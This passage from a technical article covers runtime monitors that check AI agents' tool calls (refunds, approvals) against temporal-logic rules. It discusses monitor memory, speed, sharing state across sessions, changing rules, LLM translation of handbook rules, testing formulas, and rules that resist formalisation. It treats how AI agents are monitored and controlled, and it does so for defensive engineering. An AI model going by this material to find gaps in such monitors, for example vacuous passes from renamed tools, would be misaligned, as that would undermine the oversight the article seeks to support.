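Some tools avoid creating unnecessary monitors. PyMOP lets a rule's author specify which events create a monitor. For the rule that freezes refunds during a fraud review, only the start of a review has to create one, so orders that never go under review take no memory. PyMOP's most advanced algorithm also analyses the rule in advance to find combinations of values that cannot lead to a violation. Neither method saves much for R2, because the first event that matters for an order can be either an approval or an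 unapproved refund.

PyMOP also deletes monitors that can no longer reach a verdict. It relies on Python, which removes an object from memory when no part of the program can use it any more. Once Python removes a file object, PyMOP can delete its monitor too, because no further event can involve that object. A monitor for an order number in an agent's log can't be deleted this way, because no programming language can rule out that a customer will mention o41 again in five years.

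Deleting a monitor is risky even when its rule can no longer be violated. After the approval, R2 can never be violated for order o41, but if the tool deleted that order's monitor, the next large refund would create a new one with no record of the approval and trigger a false alarm. *BDDs on the run* describes how DejaVu automatically discards values that no longer affect the verdict. This method could not discard o41 either, because the stored approval affects the verdict on a later refund.

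The shop can solve this by logging an `archive(o)` event when an order can no longer receive refunds, and changing the condition in R2 to

`(NOT archive(o)) SINCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`

A table-based monitor can then delete the order's row when the event arrives. The payment system has to refuse refunds on archived orders, or the monitor will report a previously approved refund as a violation.

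### Measured speeds

Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly in 2017, on a computer with two six-core 2.93 GHz Xeon processors and 32 GB of memory. One rule let a user access a file only while the user was logged in and the file was open. The traces began with many logins and file openings, so that both tools had to store a lot of data.

| Events | DejaVu | MonPoly | MonPoly's time per event |
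|---|---|---|---|
| 11,006 | 3.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.2 ms |
| 110,006 | 6.1 s | 241.9 s | 2.2 ms |
| 1,100,006 | 36.8 s | 58,455.8 s | 53 ms |

On the longest trace, DejaVu needed about 0.03 ms per event. MonPoly was faster on the shortest trace, but it took longer per event as it stored more data. MonPoly is probably faster now than it was in this comparison, because the MonPoly project has developed better data structures for ONCE and SINCE, which Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe.

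Diagrams did worse on a rule that relates every pair of items in a queue by requiring them to leave in the order they entered. With 5,051 events, DejaVu took 195 seconds and MonPoly took 158. With 10,101 events, DejaVu stopped with an error, while MonPoly finished in 1,140 seconds, or 113 ms per event. A rule requiring the agent to answer complaints in the order they arrive would have the same structure.

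Shen and colleagues measured slicing on a server with four virtual processors and 15 GB of memory. With all 73 rules active, PyMOP's most advanced algorithm made the projects' tests take 12 times as long on average, with a median of about six and a maximum of 849. The simplest online algorithm made them take 34 times as long on average, partly because it searches all earlier combinations of values at every event. When projects failed with the simpler algorithms, they had either run for more than four hours or run out of memory, often because of the number of monitors.

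These slowdowns are large because the events were ordinary program steps, such as opening a file, which take very little time. The average monitored test run took 115 seconds, so monitoring took at most about 9 ms per event.

### Delay per call and shared state

A tool call takes much longer than opening a file because a language model has to generate it. If generation takes two seconds, a 0.03 ms check adds a negligible delay, a 9 ms check adds less than 0.5%, and the 113 ms check for the queue rule adds about 6%. For a single agent, the delay from evaluating a formula is rarely a problem.

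A monitor shared by many agents has to keep up with all their events combined. The firm in the estimate produces 200,000 events a day, an average of 2.3 per second. If the busiest minutes reach ten times the average, the monitor has to process 23 events per second. At DejaVu's speed on the file rule, it could process about 30,000 per second. At 53 ms per event, it could process only 19 per second, so calls would queue even though each check takes a small fraction of the time needed to generate a call.

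R2 and R5 also need data from more than one session. For R2, a manager may approve an order in the morning and an agent in another session may pay the refund in the afternoon. If each session had its own monitor, the afternoon monitor would wrongly report a violation because it would have no record of the approval. For R5, separate monitors would miss violations because each would add up only its own session's refunds.

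Sharing the data also causes a problem when sessions run at the same time. Suppose customer c7 has received $620 this month, and two sessions each propose another $300. If both checks read the total before either refund changes it, each calculates $920 and allows the payment, and the customer ends up with $1,220. Shen and colleagues check Python programs for a related error, in which a program checks its permission to use a file and then opens it, leaving time for an attacker to replace the file. The firm can prevent the double refund by running each customer's checks one at a time and reserving the approved amount before the next check starts.

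The measurements therefore suggest that shared state is a bigger problem for agents than the delay per call, provided the monitor can keep up with the combined traffic. This evidence is indirect because all the tests used synthetic traces or ordinary programs, and none involved a language model.

### Splitting the work across machines

R2 is easy to split across machines because each order is independent. A program can choose the machine using a hash of the order number, which is a random-looking number that is always the same for the same order. All events for o41 then go to one machine, which needs no data from the others. R5 has to be split by customer instead, which also puts all checks for one customer in sequence and so prevents the double refund. A firm that monitors both rules therefore has to send each refund to two places.

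The split is uneven if one customer accounts for a large share of the refunds. Different parts of a rule can also need different splits. *TimelyMon* (Reese, Silva and Traytel) handles this by splitting the evaluation of the formula itself. Before each join, it redistributes the data by the shared variables so that matching rows end up on the same worker. The simpler alternative is to run unmodified copies of an existing monitor on separate parts of the trace.

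Reese and colleagues tested TimelyMon on an Apple M2 Pro with ten cores and 16 GB of memory, using traces of 50,000 to 500,000 events. On one rule, a second worker cut the running time by almost 40%, compared with a theoretical best of 50%. With one worker, TimelyMon became slower than MonPoly as the traces grew, but stayed faster than VeriMon.

TimelyMon also accepts events in any order and reports each result as soon as it finds it. A firm whose logs come from several systems may value this more than speed. But TimelyMon still has to wait for all the relevant events before it can evaluate a condition such as AND NOT, since an approval that seems to be missing might only be late.

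### Changing a rule while the monitor is running

A handbook may change while a monitor holds months of data. A new monitor could replay the log, but Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) point out in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* that this requires a saved history and may mean processing much of it again. They ask when the old monitor's stored data is enough to continue with the new rule and get the same verdicts as if that rule had applied from the beginning.

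In their example, a public registry has to notify people within 30 days of certain actions, and a new law shortens the limit to 15. The monitor can always handle this change because it already stores how long each unreported action has been waiting. By the same reasoning, the shop can shorten the expiry period in R2 from 30 days to 15. The shop cannot safely lengthen it from 15 days to 30, because a monitor with a 15-day window may have deleted approvals that the new rule would count.

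Whether a monitor can switch to a new formula also depends on how the old one is written. `ONCE p OR ONCE q` and `ONCE (p OR q)` mean the same thing, but a monitor for the first stores separately whether p and q have occurred, so it can switch to `ONCE p`. A monitor for the second stores only whether at least one of them has occurred, so it can't make that switch.

Hublet and colleagues' results cover past-time rules without variables, but R2 has the same problem. With `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`, the monitor stores only the orders. If the shop later decides that only senior managers may approve large refunds, the stored data does not show which approvals still count. With `EXISTS m. ONCE approve(m,o)`, the monitor also stores the managers' names, so it can continue under the new rule. The slightly larger table may be worthwhile for a rule that is likely to change.

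An algorithm can always decide whether such a change is possible, but it may need a lot of time or memory in the worst case. Hublet and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for past-time LTL and can take exponential memory when rules have time windows over whole-number timestamps. With real-valued timestamps, the worst-case time and memory grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. They also cite an earlier algorithm for MonPoly that handles rules with variables and can make some of the possible changes, but not all.

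When the stored data is not enough, the expiry period limits how much the firm has to replay. For R2 with a new 30-day window, the firm must replay the last 30 days of approvals and refunds, about 90,000 events. Even at 53 ms per event, this takes about 80 minutes. Replaying all six million events from that period at the same speed would take more than three and a half days, so it is worth removing irrelevant events first. If approvals never expire, the new monitor needs the whole history or a list of approved orders from the approval system.

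The shop also has to decide what happens to approvals granted before the change. Under Hublet and colleagues' definition, the new rule applies to the whole trace, so a 20-day-old approval becomes invalid when the shop adopts a 15-day limit. If the shop wants existing approvals to keep their 30 days, its formula must treat them differently from approvals granted after the change.

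## Turning a handbook sentence into a tested formula

R2 specifies which order the manager has to approve. Many handbook sentences are looser, for example "Refunds over $500 must be approved by a manager first." Before anyone can write a formula for this sentence, the rule's owner has to answer at least five questions:

- Does an approval cover one order or any refund?
- Does one refund use it up?
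- Does it expire?
- Do two refunds of $300 on the same order count as one of $600?
- May managers approve refunds that they requested themselves?

### One sentence, six readings

`large_refund(o)` stands for a refund above $500 on order o. Five of the readings below have the form `ALWAYS FORALL o. (large_refund(o) → …)` and differ only in the condition after the arrow.

| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
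| Any approval | `ONCE EXISTS m, p. approve(m,p)` |
| Same order | `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)` |
| Single use | `PREVIOUS ((NOT large_refund(o)) SINCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o))` |
| Eight hours | `ONCE[0,8] EXISTS m. approve(m,o)` |
| Not the requester | `EXISTS m. (ONCE approve(m,o) AND NOT ONCE request(m,o))` |

The sixth reading, "order total", is the earlier variant of R2 that prevents split payments by applying the $500 limit to the sum of an order's refunds.

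Suppose manager m3 requests a refund for order o71 at hour 0 and approves it at hour 1. The agent then pays six refunds, and each reading of the handbook sentence gives a different set of verdicts on them.

| Reading | @2 o71, $600 | @3 o71, $550 | @4 o72, $700 | @5 o73, $300 | @6 o73, $300 | @12 o71, $520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any approval | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Same order | – | – | breach | – | – | – |
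| Single use | – | breach | breach | – | – | breach |
| Eight hours | – | – | breach | – | – | breach |
| Order total | – | – | breach | – | breach | – |
| Not the requester | breach | breach | breach | – | – | breach |

The answers can also be combined, so five yes-or-no questions allow up to 32 different rules.

The rule's owner can settle these questions without reading a formula, by deciding whether the agent should have been free to pay the $520 at hour 12. For formulas without variables, software can find such test cases. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses the Spot library to check whether any trace satisfies one formula and violates another. If no such trace exists in either direction, the formulas are equivalent. Any trace it finds shows the owner where the two readings differ.

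### A procedure for writing the formula

1. Fix the vocabulary. List the events and arguments that the log really contains. If `approve` has no amount, an approval meant for a $510 refund also covers one of $5,000.
2. Choose a pattern. The example sentence is a precedence rule. A sentence with several requirements needs several formulas.
3. Bind the data. Decide which values have to match between events, such as the order in the approval and the order in the refund.
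4. Write the formula, in past form if a gate has to enforce it.
5. Translate it back into English and ask the rule's owner whether this is the intended rule.
6. Test it on traces that should pass and traces that should fail.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a translation program numbers every requirement in the policy. It then checks that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule belongs to a requirement. This catches missed requirements and invented rules, but it can't show that a rule has the right meaning.

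### Translating the formula back

The "single use" formula translates to "Before the agent refunds more than $500 on an order, a manager must have approved that order, and the agent must not have paid another refund above $500 on it since that approval." An owner who expected one approval to cover several such refunds will see from the last clause that it does not.

The translator that turns the formula back into English should not see the original sentence, because it may repeat that sentence instead of describing the formula. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested this on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a checker could not score well just by detecting edits. One language model described the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and a second compared the two English texts.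 The score averaged how often the method accepted correct statements and how often it rejected faulty ones. The method scored 88–93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 83–89% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and had the same hints. Showing the requirement to the first model lowered the score by one to three percentage points.

These were program specifications and theorems, not temporal formulas. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal statement, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model tested. Keeping the translator blind is still an easy precaution, and it is especially useful when the reviewer is a busy manager.

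A program can also translate a formula back into ordinary language using fixed phrases. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) do this for robot instructions in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, and ask the user to approve the result before the robot moves. Fixed phrases follow the formula exactly, but they become hard to read when operators are nested.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also turn the English description into a second formula and check whether it is equivalent to the first. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A mismatch may be due to an ambiguous sentence or a mistake. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model can mistranslate a rule the same way twice.

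### Tests that should pass and tests that should fail

A formula that forbids everything catches every breach, so a test set also needs permitted actions. Palumbo and colleagues saw this problem with an airline's policy, which a language model translated five times into Datalog, a database query language. During development, all five translations agreed with a language-model judge on every recorded decision. The researchers then tested each one on three new tasks, with five runs per task. Two translations matched a handwritten policy's perfect score, but the worst completed only 10 of its 15 runs.

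Seven of the eight failures across all the translations were cancellations that the policy should have allowed. The main mistake was to demand a covered reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only from customers who rely on travel insurance. The judge had labelled all three attempts to cancel in the development runs as violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have passed the same test.

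In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) leave a similar question open. They translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, an access-control language, and replayed recorded runs of an agent that works with patient records. On ordinary tasks, the translated policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Many of these blocks may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every write. But the researchers measured only how much the policy blocked, so a policy that banned all writes would have scored at least as well.

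### Vacuous passes

R2 holds vacuously on any trace without a refund above $500, because nothing in the trace triggers the rule. The agent may have paid only small refunds that day, or an engineer may have renamed the payment tool `issue_refund`, so that the event mapping no longer recognises it. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about tool names, data fields or message senders can produce a rule that never matches anything, without any error message.

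A monitor can expose vacuous passes by reporting how often each rule was triggered. On the shop's trace, R2 has two triggers and one violation. If a rule normally has forty triggers a day and suddenly has none after a software update, someone should check the mapping before trusting the rule's passes. If the monitor reports only verdicts, the author can add the formula `ALWAYS FORALL o. (NOT large_refund(o))`. If both this formula and R2 hold, R2's pass is vacuous.

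### Mutation tests

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The author makes a small change to the formula and runs the test traces again. If every trace gives the same result as before, the tests cannot tell the right formula from the altered one. R2 might get these five changes:

| Change to R2 | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|
| `a > 500` becomes `a ≥ 500` | An unapproved refund of exactly $500 |
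| The approval may be for any order | An approval for o71, then a $700 refund for o72 |
| `ONCE` becomes `EVENTUALLY` | A $700 refund, then its approval |
| `ONCE` becomes `PREVIOUS` | An approval, an unrelated event, then the refund |
| The outer `ALWAYS` is missing | An unapproved $700 refund as the second event |

The shop's ten-event trace reveals only three of these changes, even if the monitor lists every breach separately. It misses the first because it contains no refund of exactly $500, and the fourth because the approval for o41 happens to come immediately before the refund. Two more traces would reveal both changes.

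Some changes to a formula, such as replacing `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)` with `EXISTS m. ONCE approve(m,o)`, survive every test because they don't alter its meaning. So when a change survives, the author has to work out whether a test is missing or the two formulas are equivalent.

### How well language models translate rules

A machine translation can contain two kinds of error. Structural errors are mistakes in the logic, such as a misplaced bracket or EVENTUALLY instead of ONCE. Vocabulary errors link a phrase to the wrong event, for example by matching "approved by a manager" to an event that records the customer's consent.

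*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents VLTL-Bench, which separately measures how well a system translates a sentence's logic and how well it links the sentence's phrases to events. The sentences come from 43 templates, filled with details from a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission or a set of traffic lights. Each has a correct formula, a list linking its phrases to events, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

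| Step | Best results |
|---|---|
| Finding the phrases that describe events | 93–97% average overlap with the correct phrases |
| Translating the sentence with placeholders for those phrases | 88–92% with GPT-4.1-mini, 100% with a small model trained for the task |
| Linking every phrase in a sentence to the right event | 69% in search and rescue, 51% for traffic lights, 13% in the warehouse |

Linking was by far the weakest step. In the warehouse, for example, a model had to link "glass for alcoholic beverage" to `wine_glass` and "long chair" to `bench`. The best complete system scored between 46% and 60%, but these scores are probably too high, since they far exceed the 13% for linking in the warehouse. They are also almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both example traces, and a formula can do that even if it contains a wrong event. The models ranged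 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, so current ones may link phrases much better.

Bayat and colleagues tested newer models on harder logic. They generated 1,475 formulas, most of them at random, and produced four English versions of each. A model's translation back into logic counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 63%. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while sentence length mattered less. In a separate test on sentences describing a robot's movements between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 got 48% right.

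These figures are pessimistic for handbook rules because some of the formulas had dozens of operators, whereas R2 has only a few, and some of the English was faulty. After a review, people rewrote 29% of the machine-made paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by 9 to 11 points.

Results from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. On VLTL-Bench's templates, Bayat and colleagues measured 69% for Opus 4.7 and 74% for GPT-5.5 without examples. Both scores are lower than the older GPT-4.1-mini's in the original study. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at logic, so differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of the gap.

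Quansah and Bonnah found mostly structural errors. They built their own translator and gave it a definition of every event name, but only 28% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference formula. Automatic checks for syntax errors, contradictions and formulas that are always true caught 28% of the wrong ones. In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that passed these checks, 41% had the wrong scope, such as `(p UNTIL q) → r` instead of `p UNTIL (q → r)`. Another 28% confused similar operators, such as UNTIL and WEAK UNTIL, and 26% had vocabulary errors.

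VLTL-Bench combines simple logic with many possible events, while the requirements in Quansah and Bonnah's benchmark are often deeply nested and come with definitions. Handbook rules usually have simple logic, like those in VLTL-Bench, so for a company with hundreds of tools and data fields, choosing the wrong tool or field is probably a greater risk than getting the logic wrong.

Xiao and colleagues split the translation into two tasks. A language model writes a formula with placeholders, and a fixed program then matches the placeholders to a list of conditions that the monitor can check. The program can't invent a condition, though it may still choose the wrong one. People then review an English version of the formula. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how accurate the translations were, and they left fully automatic translation to future work.

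Kamath and colleagues tested machine-written rules on an agent serving customers in a simulated shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into rules, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, acted as the agent. The agent complied in every run and completed 42.11% of the tasks, both the same as under handwritten rules. The machine-written rules contained some extra checks, which evidently did no harm here. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one benchmark and one agent, and it doesn't show how many individual rules were right.

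Ambiguous sentences complicate all such scores. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one benchmark of difficult sentences accepts only the reading an expert had in mind, so another reasonable reading counts as an error. The evaluation in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) instead calls for all admissible readings. Rule authors can likewise ask a model for several readings of a sentence and show the rule's owner a trace on which those readings differ.

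### Rules that block each other

Even correctly translated rules can conflict. Suppose the security team writes "Verify the customer before doing anything else", and the fraud team writes "Verify customers by asking about an order you have opened". If `call` is true at every tool call, including verification, the rules are

`ALWAYS (call → ONCE verify)`

`ALWAYS (verify → ONCE open)`

Each rule is reasonable, but together they block every action. The agent must verify before making any other call, including the call to `open` that must come before verification.

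To check for consistency, the author joins the rules with AND, adds a requirement to do some work, such as `EVENTUALLY call`, and looks for a trace that satisfies the combined formula. In this case, no such trace exists.

Running a separate check for each tool is better. Without the security team's rule, R1 and the fraud team's rule together prevent the agent from opening an order or verifying a customer, but it can still use its other tools. The check with `EVENTUALLY call` would therefore pass, while the one with `EVENTUALLY open` would fail.

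When a check fails, the author needs to know which rules are responsible. A minimal conflicting set is a group of rules that conflict, but stop conflicting if any one of them is removed. A simple method finds one such set:

1. Start with all the rules and the requirement that made the check fail.
2. Leave out one rule and repeat the check.
3. If the remaining rules still conflict, discard the rule. Otherwise, put it back.
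4. Continue until every rule has had its turn.

With forty rules, this takes forty checks, but there may be more than one minimal set. If the handbook contains R1 and both teams' rules, the check with `EVENTUALLY open` has two minimal sets, one with the security and fraud rules and the other with R1 and the fraud rule. An author who found only the first might relax the security rule and still have an agent that can't open any orders. The fraud rule is in both sets, so changing it solves both problems. For example, the verification tool could choose the question, so that the agent no longer needs to open an order first.

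Xiao and colleagues' system lists all the minimal sets. It also adds basic facts about numbers, such as that a count cannot be both at most five and more than seven. Without these facts, a solver that treats each comparison as a separate event name would miss the contradiction. The system ignores rules whose starting assumptions can never hold together, because a weekday rule and a weekend rule may demand opposite things without conflicting.

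## Rules that resist formalisation

R7 requires the agent to hand over to a person when the customer seems distressed. If the handover has to happen within an hour, the formula is an ordinary response rule with a deadline:

`ALWAYS FORALL c. (distressed(c) → EVENTUALLY[0,1] handover(c))`

R7 is hard to formalise because no system in the shop logs `distressed(c)`, so somebody has to read the conversation to know whether it occurred. Most rules that resist formalisation have simple logic but, like R7, depend on a word that nobody can fully define in terms of logged events. A rule's owner can clear up an ambiguous sentence by choosing a reading, but even R7's owner would have to look at each conversation to decide whether `distressed(c)` occurred.

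The remedy depends on why the rule resists.

| Cause | Workplace rule | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | "Answer complaints promptly" | An agreed definition, such as four working hours |
| Judgement about text | "Be courteous", R7 | Standard wording in some cases, otherwise only a reader |
| Purpose | "Open records only for a business need" | More recording exposes some breaches, but nothing proves compliance |
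| Discretion and unlisted exceptions | "Managers may waive the return fee in deserving cases" | Recording shows who decided, but nothing shows whether the case was deserving |
| Unrecorded facts | "Refund only goods that came back undamaged" | More recording |

### Vague standards and open texture

A monitor can't check a rule that says "promptly" until the rule's owner replaces the word with a time limit. "Make a reasonable effort to reach the customer" is harder to formalise. The owner might define it as two phone calls and an email, but an agent that sent the email and made both calls at 3 a.m. would meet that definition without making a reasonable effort.

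The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but people can disagree about an electric toy car. Careful drafting reduces such doubts but doesn't remove them, because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. To decide about the toy car, somebody has to weigh quiet in the park against the children's enjoyment. Even R1 has some open texture. "Verify" clearly covers a password check, but it might or might not cover a customer whom a colleague recognised by voice. A formula gives a verdict in both cases only because its author decided in advance what counts as verification.

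Sometimes a formula can isolate the vague word. The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), normally requires a hospital to let patients opt out of its directory. If that is not practicable, for example because the patient is in a coma, the hospital must offer the choice once it becomes practicable. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, write this duty in a form equivalent to

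`(NOT practicable) WEAK UNTIL offer_opt_out`

The formula expresses the timing exactly and leaves `practicable` for a person to judge.

### The content of messages

Checking a rule like "be courteous" requires a judgement about the agent's words. The log already contains every word the agent wrote, so recording more does not help.

Standard wording removes the need for that judgement in some cases. US banks have to send customers an annual notice of their privacy practices. DeYoung and colleagues suggest having a bank's lawyers approve one text, so that a program only has to check that every customer received it. The shop could treat its refund confirmations the same way. Cui and colleagues require agents to exchange structured messages, so a rule can remove the phone number from any patient record sent to a supervisor. The rule works on the `phone` field, so if the message also had a field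 for free-text notes, the rule would miss a phone number written there.

Neither method suits a conversation with an upset customer, because courtesy depends on what the customer has just said. When a customer reports a death, a cheerful standard reply is worse than a clumsy one written for that customer.

### Purpose and intent

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) quotes a bank policy that lets employees access customer information "for business purposes only". An `open` event looks the same whether the agent opened an order to answer its owner's complaint or to satisfy someone else's curiosity. According to the paper, earlier enforcement methods assumed that somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose.

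One approach defines purpose through planning. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a best plan for achieving that purpose. Suppose a physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. The reason could be diagnosis or profit. An auditor models how each possible action would affect the diagnosis and works out the best plans for treating the patient. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, the physician could have reached the diagnosis without sending it. No best plan for treatment would then include sending it, so the auditor can conclude that the physician did not send it for treatment.

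An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to achieve it. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, sending the record to one of them is still for treatment. The plan does not have to succeed either, since a test ordered for diagnosis may be inconclusive.

This method can rule out a purpose but never confirm it, because an action that fits a treatment plan may still have been done for profit. An audit can therefore prove some breaches of a rule that allows access only for treatment, but it cannot prove compliance. The reverse is true of a rule that forbids use for marketing, where an audit can sometimes prove compliance but cannot prove a breach. Tschantz and colleagues also report difficulties when someone pursues several purposes at once, as most people do.

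A full model of useful actions would be a lot of work for a shop. A cruder formula requires every access to fall within an open case for that customer:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, o. (open(c,o) → ((NOT case_closed(c)) SINCE case_opened(c)))`

This catches an agent that opens a customer's order when the customer has no current case. It does not catch an agent that looks at c9's order history needlessly while c9 has a complaint open. The shop could also make the agent log a reason for each access, but the monitor could check only that the agent gave a reason, not whether it is true.

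### Discretion and unlisted exceptions

Exceptions that can be listed in advance belong in the formula, but some rules rely on discretion because nobody can list every case. For example, a shop may let managers waive a fee for customers who deserve it. If the shop logs each waiver with the manager's name and the amount, a monitor can check that the manager had the authority and stayed within a limit. It cannot check whether the customer deserved the waiver, and defining "deserving" precisely enough to check would remove the manager's discretion.

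HIPAA similarly lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. DeYoung and colleagues represent the suspicion as a condition that only a person can evaluate, because without that condition the clause would let hospitals disclose the records of anyone who had died.

Other exceptions are hidden in sentences that sound absolute. "Never give out a customer's address" seems to have no exceptions until a courier has to deliver a parcel. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) sets out a test for such sentences in access-control policies:

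1. Someone reads only the prose description of a policy and writes down every sentence that seems to forbid something outright.
2. The researchers freeze this list so that nobody can adjust it later.
3. A program compares each prohibition with the policy's formal rules over every possible request, and counts the requests that the rules allow despite the prohibition.

The reader must not see the formal rules first, because knowing the exceptions would affect the wording. A shop that has no formal rules yet could compare its prohibitions with past decisions by experienced staff. It could then add any exceptions it found to the formula, but the next unusual case might still need a new exception.

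### Facts that no system records

If the warehouse does not log the condition of returned goods, a monitor cannot check whether the agent refunded a damaged item. This cause is the easiest to fix because, as with the payment methods in R6, the missing fact is definite and somebody already knows it.

*Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki et al., 2011) gives three reasons why a log may not show whether a rule was followed. A record may be missing, a required event may not have happened yet, or the rule may depend on a subjective condition. Better logging supplies missing records and waiting shows whether the event happens, but neither resolves a subjective condition. Anyone who receives an "undecided" verdict needs to know which reason applies, or they may wait months when the rule needs a person's judgement.

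### What happened with two US privacy laws

DeYoung and colleagues formalised every clause about the transmission of information in HIPAA and in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the US law on the privacy of financial records. With the legal text and explanations, the formalisation takes up about 120 pages. They left out sections with general requirements, such as a duty to develop standards for keeping customer records secure, because these do not describe any particular action.

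The logic was adequate for the clauses they included, but the conditions inside the formulas were often impossible to check by machine. All the clauses except one in GLBA depend on what a message contains. Virtually all the HIPAA clauses and half of the GLBA clauses involve purposes or beliefs. DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much human work each clause would need for every disclosure:

| Work per disclosure | HIPAA | GLBA |
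|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |
| Total clauses | 84 | 15 |

The top row is optimistic because it assumes organisations adopt standard messages and redesign some of their procedures. For example, a hospital could give its information desk access to directory data only, so every disclosure by the desk would be for directory purposes. Even with such changes, 80% of the HIPAA clauses would need some human judgement, compared with 47% of the GLBA clauses.

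In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) estimated that a program could check every condition in 17 of the 84 formalised HIPAA clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

Their algorithm gives each condition one of three values: true, false or unknown. It resolves whatever the log can settle and returns a shorter formula that contains only the rest. In one of their examples, an organisation must answer a request for personal records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at the latest. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The log has another entry on day 7, and on day 11 Bob from the records department sends her a message. The program confirms from the log that Alice made the request, that Bob worked in the right department and that the message went out in time. A human auditor then has to answer three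 questions:

- Did the message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

If the message did not contain the record, another reply by day 33 could still satisfy the rule. Garg and colleagues prove that the shorter formula always gives the same result as the original once the missing answers arrive, and that it contains no conditions already settled by the log. This is much more useful in practice than a bare "undecided", because the auditor receives specific questions instead of the whole case.

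There may still be too many questions to answer. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns from earlier audits how many cases of each kind to inspect, given the audit budget and the losses that violations cause.

Chowdhury and colleagues later built a faster monitor, but checking still required judgement. Their formula for the GLBA rule on notifying customers includes the condition that a message is a notice of disclosure, and someone or something has to determine whether it is.

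### What happened with the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has 99 articles. *Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) classifies 47 of them as dealing with matters such as regulators, penalties and national law, and 33 as dealing with how an organisation is run, for example its duty to appoint a data protection officer. These 80 articles were not candidates for formalisation. The paper expresses parts of eight of the remaining 19 as 11 MFOTL formulas. Many of the other provisions regulate the content of communications or require data to be accurate.

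Two of the 11 formulas are not monitorable. One requires an organisation to delete personal data eventually, with no deadline. The other is meant to express the principle that organisations should collect only the data they need, and it requires them to use whatever they collect. Arfelt and colleagues point out that this is probably too strict, because an airline collects emergency contacts that it hopes never to use.

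The remaining formulas check that an action happened, and a person judges how well it was done. For instance, whenever a company uses personal data, the monitor checks for earlier consent or an earlier claim of another legal basis, but not whether a court would accept that claim.

Arfelt and colleagues tried the formulas on the log of a Danish foundation that awards grants to lawyers and architects. The log had 12,151 events from 587 applications. They first had to translate its entries into the events of the formulas, which took knowledge of how the foundation worked. An application counted as consent, for example, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a consent box. MonPoly then found 17 violations:

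- In seven cases, an applicant's account number was in the system before the foundation had approved the grant, so there was no legal basis for having it.
- In one case, the foundation paid a grant without any recorded approval.
- In eight cases, applicants withdrew and the foundation never deleted their data.
- In one case, the log recorded a payment after the application was marked as complete and its data as deleted.

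The log dates from before the GDPR applied, so the foundation had not broken the law. The findings range from a payment recorded late to having no procedure for deleting withdrawn applications. Arfelt and colleagues write that there were no false positives by the letter of the law, since even trivial mistakes are violations. The log lacked the events needed to check some formulas, including the one on customers' right to see their data.

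### Would a workplace handbook do better?

The shares for privacy law may not apply to workplace rules. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) contrasts privacy law with tax codes, which are complicated by many variables and conditions but have few rules about time. An expenses policy, with its rates and limits, resembles a tax code and should be easier to check. A customer-service handbook is closer to privacy law, because so much depends on what people write to one another.

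Of the shop's seven rules, R1, R2, R3 and R5 need only logged events, R4 needs a definition of when a case ends, R6 needs extra data and R7 needs judgement. These rules were chosen to illustrate different problems, so their proportions mean little. Better evidence comes from the airline runs that Cao and colleagues graded, where only a quarter to a third of the errors were actions that a monitor of tool calls might catch.

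### Letting a language model decide one condition

For R7, a language model can read each customer message and log `distressed(c)` when it detects distress. The formula then handles the deadline, the matching of customers and the record of what happened. This is better than asking a model whether the whole session complied, because a person can check the model's one judgement and the rest follows by logic.

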